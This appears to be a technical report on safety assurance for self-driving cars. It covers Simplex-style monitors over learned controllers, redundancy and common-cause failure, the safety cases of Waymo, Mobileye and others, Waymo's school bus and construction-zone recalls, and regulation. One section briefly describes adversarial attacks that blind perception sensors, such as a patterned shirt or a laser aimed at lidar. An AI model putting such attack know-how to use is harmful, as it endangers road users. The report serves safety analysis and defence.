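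IEEE 2846, a 2022 standard from the engineers' association IEEE, lists the kinds of behaviour by other road users about which a safety model must make assumptions in common traffic situations, such as how hard the car ahead may brake. It does not fix the values or require a particular model, so two manufacturers can both follow it while one keeps 40 metres behind the car ahead and the other keeps 32. An assessor can still compare their assumptions item by item.

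### One intervention from alarm to stop

*Formal Verification of Safety Architectures for Automated Driving* (2023) uses RSS as the switching rule in a Simplex design. Suppose a robotaxi with this design follows a van at the safe distance of 40.4 metres. The van brakes at 8 metres per second squared, but the learned controller misjudges the scene and accelerates.

1. The gap falls below the safe distance, and the monitor registers this from its distance and speed measurements.
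2. Within half a second, the monitor hands the brakes to the backup controller. The robotaxi has covered 10.25 metres and reached 21 metres per second.
3. The backup brakes at 4 metres per second squared. The van comes to rest 2.5 seconds after it began to brake, and the robotaxi stops 3.25 seconds later, just short of the van's bumper.
4. If the learned controller seems healthy, the monitor returns control once the gap exceeds the safe distance by a clear margin, so that control does not flip back and forth. If it doesn't, the backup keeps the car stopped or brings it to the roadside. The car is then in the mitigated risk condition, which the standards call the "minimal risk condition".

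If the alarm comes too late, the car can crash. *Formal Verification of a Fail-Operational Automotive Driving System* (2021) describes the deadline that ISO 26262 sets for this, the fault-tolerant time interval. The car must reach a safe state before the interval ends, because the failure then becomes critical. If the monitor in the example takes 0.7 seconds instead of 0.5, the robotaxi needs 6.4 metres more to stop and hits the stationary van at 7.1 metres per second, or 16 mph. Braking harder than 4 metres per second squared could still prevent the crash on a dry road, but the proof would no longer guarantee that the robotaxi stops in time.

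A monitor can also raise false alarms. If it checks ten times a second, it makes 36,000 checks an hour, and one false alarm per million checks would make the car brake needlessly about every 28 hours. If the learned controller makes a dangerous mistake once in 10,000 hours, there would be about 360 false alarms for each real one. Engineers could remove isolated false alarms by making the monitor wait for three alarms in a row, but the two extra checks would add 0.2 seconds, the same delay that led to the 16 mph crash.

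*SafetyNet* (2021) tested a fallback layer in simulation that checked a learned planner's trajectories and replaced them when necessary. The planner had trained on 300 hours of driving. The layer reduced collisions by 95 percent and close calls by 40 percent, but overly passive driving increased by 29.5 percent. Collisions stayed close to zero even with less mature versions of the planner, as one would expect if safety depends mainly on the layer. The layer failed in one scene, in which the car was close to the dividing line when an oncoming vehicle suddenly changed speed.

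### Two channels and a common cause

The monitor only helps if it works when the learned controller fails. The usual argument that it will is based on redundancy. Suppose a car has two perception channels, one using cameras and the other lidar and radar, and each fails dangerously in one of 10,000 hours. That is already demanding, since a person driving two hours a day would take almost 14 years to drive that long. If the failures are independent and cause harm only when both happen in the same hour, the car fails in 10⁻⁴ × 10⁻⁴ = 10⁻⁸ of its hours, or one in 100 million. *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach* (2020) gives the same calculation.

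The hour is arbitrary. If a damaged radar unit went unnoticed for 100 hours, dangerous coincidences would be about 100 times as common. Two one-second detection gaps would coincide far less often.

Shared causes matter more than independent failures that happen to coincide. If each channel fails in 10⁻⁴ of hours, and 1 percent of those failures have a cause that also disables the other channel, both fail together in 10⁻⁴ × 0.01 = 10⁻⁶ of hours.

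| Share of failures with a common cause | Dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|
| 0% | 1 in 100 million |
| 0.01% | 1 in 50 million |
| 0.1% | 1 in 9 million |
| 1% | 1 in a million |
| 10% | 1 in 100,000 |

If the channels share 1 percent of their failures, the car misses its target by a factor of 100, and making the other failures rarer would hardly help. Engineers also cannot easily show that the share is as small as 0.01 percent. By the 3/*n* rule, they would need to observe 30,000 failures of one channel with none shared by the other. At one failure per 10,000 hours, that would take 300 million hours, as long as demonstrating the whole car's target of 10⁻⁸ per hour directly. Redundancy therefore saves test driving only if engineers have other good reasons to believe that the failures are independent.

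Werling and colleagues illustrate how testing sensors separately reduces the testing needed, using a car that brakes when at least two of its three sensors detect a pedestrian. In 1,000 encounters, the sensors miss the pedestrian zero, one and two times respectively. Allowing for the small sample, the researchers estimate the miss rates at 1, 2 and 3 in 1,002. If the misses are independent, the car fails to brake in about 1.1 of every 100,000 encounters. Reaching the same estimate by testing the whole car would take about 100,000 successful stops. The researchers justify assuming independence on the grounds that camera, lidar and radar rely on different physics, and they call it the assumption of a "first analysis".

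An attacker can undo much of this by deliberately making sensors fail together, which independent chance failures rarely do. In the same example, suppose a printed shirt hides its wearer from the most reliable of the three sensors. The car now detects her only if both of the other sensors do, and at least one of them misses her in about 1 of 200 encounters. Attacking one sensor has therefore raised the failure rate by a factor of about 450. If the attacker also aims a laser at the lidar, the car fails every time.

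A shared training set is harder to notice. The camera and lidar networks may have learned from the same recorded drives and labels. If those drives contain few children who step out from between cars, both networks may be slow to detect such a child. Separate computers and power supplies do not prevent this. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) states that replicating a component gives little protection from design faults, which are common in learned components, and recommends using different algorithms or types of sensor. *GURU* cites operating experience with nuclear plants, where software faults common to every identical copy are also the main concern. Even different types of sensor share some blind spots, since a parked SUV hides a child from all of them.

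*Certifiable State Integrity Should Be Built from Local Validity, Not Global Scale* (2026) requires the developer's safety case to cover everything that the learned controller and its backup share, including sensors, power, processors, timing and memory. The developer must also show that the monitor detects hazards early enough and that the fallback can keep the car safe.

### What developers have built

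Waymo calls the layer that checks its cars' trajectories "independent" and a "hard backstop". This layer is AI-based, so it is not the simple, verified monitor of the Simplex design. Its independence is also limited, because the decoder that generates the car's trajectories also produces signals for validating them, according to Waymo's December 2025 description. A network that fails to detect a child could then output both a path that would hit them and signals that wrongly indicate the path is safe.

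Mobileye splits perception into two subsystems, one using cameras and the other using lidar and radar. It multiplies their probabilities of missing an object to estimate the chance that both miss it. This assumes that the subsystems fail independently, though Mobileye puts the word "independence" in quotation marks. Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) governs the driving decisions, for which the company's goal is zero failures.

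For decisions with more than two options, Mobileye replaces voting with a design called Primary-Guardian-Fallback. *Navigating The Path to Autonomous Mobility*, a 2024 presentation by the company's chief executive and chief technology officer, Shashua and Shalev-Schwartz, uses finding the lane as an example. The primary system estimates where the lane is, and the guardian checks that estimate. If the guardian rejects it, the car uses the estimate of a third system, the fallback. The car uses a wrong estimate only if two of the three systems fail. Either the guardian accepts a wrong estimate from the primary, or the guardian rejects the primary's estimate, rightly or wrongly, and the fallback is wrong. If each system fails once in 1,000 cases and the failures are independent, this happens in about three cases in a million. A false alarm by the guardian alone does no harm, because the car keeps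 driving on the fallback's correct estimate.

Letting any one sensor trigger braking would triple the rate of needless braking, according to Driving Vision News' *Mobileye CEO Presentation “Now. Next. Beyond”*, which summarizes a 2025 talk by Shashua. An attacker could also stop the car with a single phantom obstacle.

NVIDIA sells driving software that combines two complete systems: an end-to-end system running a vision-language-action model called Alpamayo, and a safety-certified system with separate perception and planning. NVIDIA says the Mercedes-Benz CLA uses this design and that the safety-certified system provides redundancy in sensing, planning and execution. Constellation Research's *A look at how Mercedes Benz, Nvidia collaborated on autonomous vehicles* reports that Jensen Huang, NVIDIA's chief executive, also lists a "policy and safety evaluator" among the parts. An assessor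 would want to know how the evaluator chooses between the two systems when their outputs conflict, and which system can override the other.

Tesla and Wayve have put more of the driving task into one model. According to Understanding AI, Wayve argues that its single network adapts more easily to new cities and conditions. An assessor of either company's cars should ask which written limits still apply to the network's commands before they reach the brakes.

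### The dispute over separate checkers

Srikanth Thirumalai of Waymo told Axios that even the best AI models "still hallucinate" and that a car's answer, unlike a chatbot's, can't be refreshed. Mobileye says a network trained to imitate people learns what is common instead of what is correct. Because many drivers roll through stop signs, Mobileye expects such a network to do the same, whereas a written rule can forbid it.

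Tesla's Ashok Elluswamy could reply to this that he found human values hard to put into code. A rule that is too simple makes the car drive worse, as with the passive behaviour in the SafetyNet tests. A monitor based on the Santa Monica scene might require the car to be able to stop for a child who appears two metres ahead, from behind any parked or queuing vehicle. With a delay of 0.2 seconds and braking at 8 metres per second squared, the car could then go no faster than about 10 mph along every street with parked cars. Mobileye uses a similar street to argue that the safest driving is not always the best, and wants regulators to define how much risk is reasonable.

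This objection is stronger against rules that specify how the car should drive than against rules that only forbid certain manoeuvres. A monitor can reject a gap that is too small to stop in without having a rule for when it is polite to let someone merge. The learned controller can make that decision, and any others, within the monitor's limit.

The other objection, which is harder to answer, is that RSS needs the positions and speeds of other road users, and in most cars these come from neural networks. If the detector misses a child, the checker calculates safe distances as if the child were not there and approves the trajectory. A checker that uses the same perception system as the planner can catch planning errors but not missed objects, and several of the most effective attacks make the detector miss objects.

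Developers can give the checker its own way to detect obstacles. For example, a simple program could brake for any solid group of lidar returns in the car's path without identifying the object, so it would not need to recognize a child to brake for one. But the program might also brake for steam or a drifting plastic bag, so its designers would have to choose between false alarms and late ones. *Synergistic Simplex* moves the Simplex pattern from control to perception and lets the learned and safe parts cooperate.

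The same dispute extends to how to combine sensors. Shashua and Shalev-Shwartz argue that one large network trained on all sensors together tends to rely on those that are easiest to learn from, and gains little from the others for a long time during training. They prove this for a small artificial example, in which training a separate system for each sensor and taking a vote does much better. The proof does not establish how real driving networks behave, and their company, Mobileye, sells the alternative. Still, the result gives an assessor a reason to test an end-to-end system with each sensor switched off in turn, to see whether the network can use the others.

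This evidence supports requiring a separate checker, but the developer has to show what the checker can detect on its own. An AI-based layer with its own sensor data may protect a half-hidden child better than a formally verified rule that depends on the main detector.

### When stopping is not safe

All these designs need a safe state to end in, usually a standstill for a car. Koopman and Wagner compare the few seconds it takes to stop to diverting an aircraft. The backup has one simple task and little time to fail. If it fails dangerously once in 10,000 hours, its chance of doing so during a ten-second stop is about 1 in 3.6 million, provided it was working when it took over.

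A backup system has to be ready at once. *Safety Analysis for Vehicle Guidance Systems with Dynamic Fault Trees* (2019) compares a backup that runs continuously alongside the main system with one that starts only when needed. In the first design, the main path can have ordinary software quality, while the reduced backup path must meet ASIL D. Running the backup continuously avoids the start-up delay but uses power and computing capacity on every trip.

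*Contingency Planning for Safety-Critical Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) points out that the car must remain safe throughout the manoeuvre, not only at its end. It also warns that the logic for handing over control has its own failure modes, which research on algorithms tends to neglect.

Braking can cause a crash. A robotaxi that brakes at 8 metres per second squared from 45 mph stops in 25 metres. A driver behind it who reacts and brakes like the careful driver in the UN's motorway model needs about 55 metres, and will hit it unless he was at least 30 metres back. If the robotaxi brakes at 4 metres per second squared, a gap of 9 metres is enough. A fallback that always brakes as hard as it can is therefore a poor response to an alarm that is probably false.

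The safety of stopping depends on where the car stops. Stopping on a level crossing, in a tunnel or in the middle lane of a motorway can be more dangerous than driving on, and a car that blocks a fire station can endanger people far away. After a car hits a pedestrian, pulling over can be the worst choice because the car may drag the person, as happened in the Cruise crash. If a fault in a shared map or data connection affects a whole fleet, hundreds of cars may stop at once, even if each one follows its fallback procedure correctly.

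Giving the car several planners can help it avoid needless stops. *The Safety Shell* (2023) proposes a design that compares several driving channels and switches to one that has a safe way around the hazard, stopping the car only if none does. In tests, its three-channel version was safer than all the two-channel designs and could continue the trip more often than any other design. But if every channel and the fallback are about to become unsafe, it does not yet choose the least dangerous of them. Developers can make such situations rarer by planning routes with regular places to stop and excluding roads without them from the operational design domain.

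## Judging the safety case before and after release

A test result, a proof or a backup controller counts towards approval only if the developer explains in the safety case what it shows about the vehicle. The assessor looks for weak steps in this argument before release, and has to look again whenever the fleet behaves unexpectedly or the developer retrains a network.

### Claims, arguments and evidence

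A claim is a statement that can turn out to be false, such as "the car stops for school buses". Evidence is a test result, an analysis or a record, and an argument explains why the evidence supports the claim. Engineers often draw these as a tree in Goal Structuring Notation, with the main claim at the top. *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles*, by researchers at the University of Warwick and an engineer at Wayve, warns that developers sometimes draw the tree to document decisions they have already made.

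UL 4600, the standard for safety cases, lists the subjects that a safety case must cover, along with common mistakes, and requires an independent assessment. It sets no maximum crash rate and prescribes no road test. It also requires safety performance indicators, which are measurements that show after release whether a claim still holds. For example, a developer that claims its cars stop for school buses would have to count how often they fail to stop.

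AMLAS, a method from the University of York, covers the learned parts of a system. Developers define what the network does in the vehicle, derive its safety requirements, and collect evidence on the data, training, tests and installation. *A Scalable Framework* notes that AMLAS still requires a lot of manual work and focuses on development, so it does not fully deal with systems that keep learning in use.

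Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby developed Assurance 2.0 partly to counter confirmation bias, since people who have spent years building a system tend to look for evidence that it works. The developer must search for "defeaters", which are reasons why a claim might be false, and either refute them or openly accept them as remaining risk. Each step of the argument must also do one of five things: make a vague claim precise, replace a claim with an equivalent one, split a claim into subclaims, support it with a calculation or connect it to evidence.

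According to *A Scalable Framework*, Assurance 2.0 has no standard way to check that the subclaims cover everything. The paper therefore proposes a checklist with questions about people, machines, methods, materials, measurement and environment for each phase of development and use. The list can remind a developer to consider remote staff, but it won't show that two particular programs interact badly.

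### A fragment about school buses

Every US state requires drivers to stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. A precise safety claim would be that the car stops before it reaches the bus and stays there until the lights are off and the arm is retracted, with fewer than one failure in 100,000 encounters. "The car stops for school buses" is too vague, because a car could meet that description by stopping and then driving off a second later.

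Blad quotes Waymo's chief safety officer as saying that the company's cars handle thousands of school bus encounters a week. If 3,000 a week involve a bus with its signals on, the limit allows about one failure per school year. By the 3/*n* rule, showing directly that the cars meet the limit takes 300,000 of these encounters without a failure, or nearly three school years. The developer therefore has to split the claim into parts it can test sooner.

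| Subclaim | Evidence | Possible defeaters |
|---|---|---|
| The car's stopping rules match the law. | Legal review for each state, turned into test scenes | The duty to stop may differ on divided roads, or the law may have changed. |
| The car recognises the bus and its signals in time. | Detection rates by distance, weather and type of bus; track tests with real buses | The data may lack low sun, a lorry hiding the stop arm or a local light pattern. |
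| The car stops and stays stopped. | Long simulated and staged stops, with traffic waiting behind and emergency vehicles approaching | Another goal, such as clearing the road, may take priority over waiting. |
| Remote staff do not send the car past the bus. | Error rates in trials where staff don't know they are being tested | Staff may not see the signals clearly, and the car may obey a wrong answer. |
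| The company notices failures. | Comparison of the cars' logs with recordings from cameras on the buses | The cameras may show violations that the logs missed. |

The developer also has to argue that the subclaims together are enough, and a calculation can test this. Suppose that in a million encounters the car fails to recognise the signals twice and drives off too early another two times. It also asks remote staff for advice in 1 percent of encounters, and they wrongly send it on once in 500 answers. Their errors add 0.01 × 0.002 × 1,000,000 = 20 failures per million, twice the limit of ten for the whole car, so testing only the driving software would miss most of the risk.

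### Waymo's school bus failures

On 22 September 2025, a Waymo car slowed to 5 mph for a school bus and then drove on before the bus had retracted its stop arm. Waymo reported in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) that it discovered this through its own monitoring and later identified it as the first known result of a software defect. In Atlanta, another Waymo car drove around a stopped school bus, close to students who were getting off. NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October and thought similar incidents had likely happened earlier, since Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week.

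That month, Waymo's engineers examined a rise in such events and found a cause. On 30 October a company committee decided to release a correction outside the normal schedule, and all affected cars received it between 5 and 17 November. On 10 December Waymo filed a recall covering the software in 3,067 vehicles. The cars already had the new software, but the recall put the defect and remedy on record so that NHTSA could later check whether the remedy had worked.

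By late November, the Austin school district had documented 19 incidents and asked Waymo to stop operating while students were getting on and off buses. On 24 November, an NHTSA official asked Waymo whether it had done so (Topka, 2025, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*). The agency followed with *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025) on 3 December. CBS News' *U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses* (2025) reported that, according to the district, Waymo had refused the request and had received its 20th citation by 1 December.

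School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* reports 24 incidents by mid-January. The Independent's *Waymo cars breaking law in Austin despite software update, new video shows* (2026) describes a 19 December recording of a car slowing without fully stopping while an adult and a child crossed in front of it. It also reports that children were visible in seven of the first 22 incidents.

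NHTSA opened a recall query on 6 November 2026 to find out whether the remedy was adequate and what had caused the later incidents. It said that most of the incidents it had identified happened after 17 November 2025, when every car had the correction. Opening a query does not mean that NHTSA has found that the remedy failed.

Waymo says that none of the incidents behind the recall led to a collision, and that its cars could still detect and avoid people while passing a bus. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that the company believed its November update had made the cars better than human drivers in these situations. Waymo later reported further improvements and no citations since March 2026, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026).

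### How much the counts show

NHTSA's finding that most incidents came after the correction and Waymo's claim of improvement can both be true. NHTSA keeps its total confidential, according to Bot Mutiny's blog post *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026). Waymo attributed 12 citations to the defect, all from before the end of the rollout. If NHTSA's total includes those 12, at least 13 incidents must have come later to make a majority. The defective release was in wide use for about nine weeks, so 12 incidents is about 1.3 a week. About 36 school weeks passed between the correction and the query, so 13 incidents is about 0.4 a week. The correction could therefore have reduced the frequency of incidents by almost three quarters even if most of them came after it.

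The absence of citations since March would be stronger evidence of improvement. Austin documented 19 incidents in about the first 13 weeks of the 2025 school year. At that rate, there would be about 29 in the roughly 20 school weeks between the end of March and early November 2026, so chance cannot explain a count of zero. This assumes that the district's cameras and police worked as before, and nobody outside the company appears to have confirmed the count. The zero count would also apply to Waymo's later software, whereas NHTSA is asking about its November 2025 correction.

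An assessor testing the claim in the fragment needs the number of encounters as well as the number of failures. *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses* (FOX 7 Austin, 2026) cites an assistant chief of the district's police, who said that about 98 percent of people ticketed for passing a bus did not get a second ticket that semester. Waymo got 24, but the comparison is unfair because its fleet meets far more buses than any one driver. If the fleet met 3,000 buses with active signals a week, the 12 citations in nine weeks would be one per 2,250 encounters. That rate is 44 times the fragment's limit, and it leaves out violations that no camera recorded.

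Comparing a car with other drivers can also set too low a standard. Before deciding on the recall, Waymo's Safety Board looked at how often humans illegally pass school buses. The incident of 12 January suggests that this is common in Austin. According to the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), six vehicles passed the bus. Five had human drivers, and the sixth was the Waymo car, which had been the first to stop. A car can easily be better than these drivers and still be worse than a competent and careful driver.

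### Whether a learned component was the cause

Waymo's cars have features that keep them from blocking priority vehicles, including school buses. In August 2025, the company finished releasing an update that changed how its software predicts what other road users intend to do. After the update, the software could wrongly classify a car waiting for a school bus as blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and make the car drive on to clear the road. Waymo then corrected the software so that it no longer put clearing the road ahead of waiting for the bus.

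Waymo uses a learned decoder to predict other road users' movements, so a learned component may well have been involved. But the company did not say in its recall report whether the changed prediction method was learned or whether engineers had written the priority by hand. The report's field for the cause is blank. Two hand-written programs could have interacted in the same way, so the case does not show that a neural network failed.

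It does show that a change in one part of the software can invalidate evidence about another part. The features for clearing the road had not caused this problem before, and the developers could have cited the features' good record. In the fragment, the third subclaim failed because another goal took priority over waiting. Testing whether the car recognises a school bus would not have revealed this failure.

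Other incidents may have had other causes. Austin had documented 19 incidents by late November, but Waymo attributed only 12 citations across all cities to the defect. Atlanta's schools count nine violations since May 2025, but most cars did not get the defective release until mid-September. On 12 January, remote staff gave a car the wrong answer, which was a failure of the fourth subclaim. Correcting the car's priorities could not have prevented that failure. The car's perception software may have contributed, since a car that had recognised the signals with confidence would not have needed to ask.

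The NTSB has not yet determined a probable cause. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Koopman expects the agency's final report to take 12 to 24 months. Until then, the assessor should treat the defect Waymo corrected as one of several possible causes.

### Construction zones and emergency scenes

In April 2026, six Waymo cars in Phoenix drove past freeway ramp-closure signs and entered construction zones, five of them on the same day. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how its operations handled planned closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into active construction lanes. Waymo restricted freeway driving again and decided on 8 June to recall the software in 3,871 vehicles. It began resuming freeway trips on 25 June with updated software that recognises construction zones better, gives them higher priority and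 slows the car when it detects that the car may be in one. This account comes from NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which Waymo submitted.

Waymo describes the defect as giving too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards "and/or failing to recognize the construction zone". The first is a planning error and the second a perception error. The field for the cause is blank here too, so the recall does not establish that a learned detector failed.

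The dates show that such failures come in clusters. On one day, seven cars running the same system made a similar mistake. Formulas that treat failures as independent would make such a day look almost impossible. The school bus defect was limited to a single recent release, but the recall for this one covers systems produced since March 2022. A developer can therefore collect years of driving evidence before a particular combination of cones, lanes and traffic exposes a weakness.

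On 8 July 2026, NHTSA wrote to developers of driverless systems about a "clear pattern" of interference with police and other emergency services. In the letter, quoted in Mondaq (2026), the agency describes cars that drove into emergency scenes, blocked ambulances, or failed to respond to flashing lights, flares, smoke, fire and cones. NHTSA called this a functional insufficiency, not a rare edge case. That makes it harder for a developer to dismiss each incident as bad luck, because emergency scenes are a normal part of city traffic.

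NHTSA did not name a company or set a performance standard in the letter. Poor recognition of flares or smoke would suggest a gap in a network's training data. A car that blocks an ambulance may have recognised it but chosen a bad place to stop. An assessor would need the logs to tell whether recognition or planning failed.

A bill by California congressman Kevin Mullin would make some of the demands measurable. Operators would have to answer an emergency hotline within 30 seconds and keep their cars out of an area within two minutes of an official notice. These requirements would help even when a car's software fails to interpret the scene, but only if someone there has time to call.

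### Monitoring after release

UN Regulation No. 185 requires monitoring and reporting after release, which let the authority check the safety case against experience. Waymo's school bus problem arose where the regulation does not apply, but it illustrates what the authority should look for.

Lagging indicators count harm that has already occurred, such as crashes and injuries, while leading indicators count warning signs, such as near misses and risky behaviour. The school bus defect involved no collisions, so it would not have appeared in crash statistics. Waymo found it by counting how often its cars passed buses with the stop arm out.

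Leading indicators also give results much sooner. Suppose a fleet has one injury crash every 1.5 million miles, about Waymo's published rate, and one near miss every 10,000 miles, and an update doubles both rates. Over the next 500,000 miles, the update raises the expected number of near misses from 50 to 100, which is easy to notice. It raises the expected number of injury crashes from 0.33 to 0.67, so the most likely number is still zero.

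Choosing a warning sign that is related to crashes is difficult. At the UN drafting group's October 2026 meeting, the European Commission presented research on recordings with 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. GlobalAutoRegs reports that the distance to the vehicle ahead distinguished crashes from normal driving with a score of 0.883, and the time to collision scored 0.832. The score is the probability that a randomly chosen crash looks more dangerous on that warning sign than a randomly chosen stretch of normal driving, so guessing would give 0.5.

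A score of 0.883 is good, but it allows many errors. If the values for crashes and for normal driving both followed bell curves of equal width, a limit that caught 80 percent of crashes would also flag 20 percent of normal driving. The indicator is therefore more useful for comparing two software versions over many miles than for judging a single incident. A developer can improve the figure by making its cars leave very large gaps, which may cause other problems in traffic.

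What a manufacturer must report also depends on how the guidance defines a failure. In July 2026, the drafters revised the part about cars that do not reach a mitigated risk condition. It now covers a car that does not reach a safe state in the way the manufacturer described in its safety case. They removed provisions on where the car stops and postponed the question of stops that contribute to a collision. If a car stopped as its safety case described but blocked an ambulance, the stop might therefore not count as this kind of failure.

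### Which evidence survives retraining

UN Regulation No. 156 requires a manufacturer to have a certificate for its software update management system, the procedures by which it prepares, checks and records updates. For each update, the manufacturer must determine whether the change affects anything that a type approval covers. If it does, the manufacturer must go back to the approval authority, which can extend the existing approval or require a new one. Approved software has an identification number, so an inspector can check which version a vehicle is running.

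This is easiest to apply when an engineer changes a known function. When a developer retrains a pedestrian detector, all its weights may change even though its description in the approval documents remains accurate. The manufacturer could argue that the function is the same, and the authority could object that the detector behaves differently. To settle the matter, the assessor has to check what each piece of evidence in the safety case depends on.

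| Evidence from the old version | Use after retraining |
|---|---|
| Legal review and list of hazards | Still valid if the car's roads and tasks are the same |
| Tests of brakes, sensors and power supplies | Still valid if the hardware and the commands it receives stay within the tested range |
| Review of the training data | Valid for the old data only |
| Simulated and staged scenes | The scenes are reusable, but the results are not |
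| Attack tests and proofs based on the weights | No longer valid |
| Tests of unchanged programs that use the network's output | Doubtful until the developer repeats them with the new output |
| Miles driven | Partly valid if the developer can show that the versions are similar |

Waymo's school bus defect is a reason to take the second-last row seriously. An unchanged program may behave differently when it receives different predictions. After a network is retrained, the safest approach is to repeat the tests of the whole car as well as those of the network.

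A lower failure total can also include new failures. Suppose the old version failed 10 of 10,000 test scenes and the new one fails 5. If those 5 are among the original 10, the new version is better on this test. But if the new version passes all 10 and fails 5 others, it has new weaknesses, and the assessor needs to look at each one. If all 5 involve school buses, that could be a reason to reject the update even though it halves the number of failures.

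Test scenes also become less informative with repeated use. If developers keep adjusting the network until it passes the same 10,000 scenes, passing is weaker evidence that it can handle new ones. An assessor can guard against this by keeping some scenes secret and replacing them after use.

A cautious rollout adds less evidence than it may seem to. A fleet that encounters 3,000 school buses a week has 6,000 encounters in two weeks. If all of them go well, the developer can be 95 percent confident that the failure rate is below one in 2,000. A rate of one in 2,000 would still mean one or two failures a week.

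### Approving the process instead of each update

On 22 October 2026, the Netherlands proposed an AI management system to the UN's working group on AI. It would add to the existing management systems for safety, cybersecurity and software updates. Authorities would check how a company manages its data, develops and tests its models, controls changes and monitors vehicles in use. According to GlobalAutoRegs' summary, the proposal is meant to avoid AI test procedures for individual products and the re-approval of model updates.

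The best argument for assessing a company's update process instead of approving each update is speed. Waymo finished updating its cars 18 days after it decided to correct the school bus defect. If an authority had taken another month to approve the update, the cars would have run the defective software for that month or stayed off the road. A developer facing such delays might also combine many changes in a few large releases, which are harder to test. An authority that understands the company's process can judge how the company will handle future updates.

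The main argument against relying on process is that a company can follow a sensible procedure and still release a car that behaves badly. Waymo monitored its fleet, investigated the rise in incidents, had committees review it, and validated the correction before releasing it, but its cars continued to pass school buses. One could reply that this process found the defect quickly and that the company reports no citations since March. An authority that had only audited the process would have had no measurement of its own to decide between these views.

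In September 2026, associations of vehicle makers and suppliers opposed a proposal to have one authority issue both a company's management certificates and its vehicle approval. They argued that authorities would end up approving the same management system two or three times, and that it was unclear what would happen to the other certificates if someone challenged one. An AI management system could raise the same problems.

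NHTSA is working on a different approach. Its head, Jonathan Morrison, wants tests of "behavioral competencies" that let a manufacturer "know with certainty whether or not the vehicle meets the requirements". Stillman reports in *US aims to set guardrails for autonomous vehicle behavior* that officials hope to finish the requirements before the end of President Trump's term. A developer would find it hard to explain away a failure on a published test for stopped school buses. But developers could train their models for that test, and no fixed list of tests covers every scene.

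An authority could combine the two approaches by auditing the process for routine retraining and running its own hidden tests on each new version. The manufacturer would need a new approval if the car failed a test or the update changed the car's operational design domain. Running an automated set of simulated scenes might delay an update by days instead of months. The UN drafters' programme for the coming years already includes system updates and the thresholds for them. Their first meeting under the new mandate is in The Hague in December 2026.

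### Signs of a weak safety case

A safety case is weak if its tests don't cover all its claims. In its recall report, Waymo makes the narrow claim that the update addresses cars that drive on to avoid blocking a priority vehicle, which may well be true. The claim that the update made the cars better than humans around school buses is much broader, and evidence about one defect cannot support it. An assessor can check whether a claim is too broad by asking which incidents would prove it false, and whether any test could have produced them.

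Another warning sign is that the developer assumes two safety checks are independent but has not tested this. A developer might count the car's perception software and its remote staff as separate checks for a school bus's signals. But the car requests help mainly in difficult scenes, and if the staff see only its camera images, whatever hides the signals from the software may hide them from a person too. Many cars may also need help at once. Waymo told California's utilities regulator that 829 of its cars drove in the affected part of San Francisco during a blackout on 20 December 2025. The cars treat dark traffic lights as four-way stops, but sometimes request confirmation from remote staff that it is safe to go. The assessor should ask to see a test in which hundreds of cars send such requests within a few minutes.

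Many safety cases leave out attacks, as the school bus fragment does. Someone could put a pattern on a bus to hide it from the detector, or hold up a fake stop arm to block a street. The safety case should state which attackers its claim covers and refer to the attack ratings and tests in the cybersecurity case. The assessor should then check that the cybersecurity case contains them, because the safety and cybersecurity teams may each have left the attack to the other.

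A developer should state in advance when it will withdraw a claim. Waymo restricted freeway driving after the construction zone incidents, but according to the Austin district it refused to stop driving at school bus hours while violations continued. For the fragment, the developer might commit to taking the cars off the road at those hours after two failures within 30 days. If the true failure rate were exactly one in 100,000, two failures would occur by chance in fewer than 1 percent of months. At the rate of the 12 citations in autumn 2025, they would occur in about 98 percent. The developer also has to state what evidence would allow the cars to return. In Phoenix, Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved its handling of planned closures, and a month later seven of its cars drove into construction zones near San Francisco.
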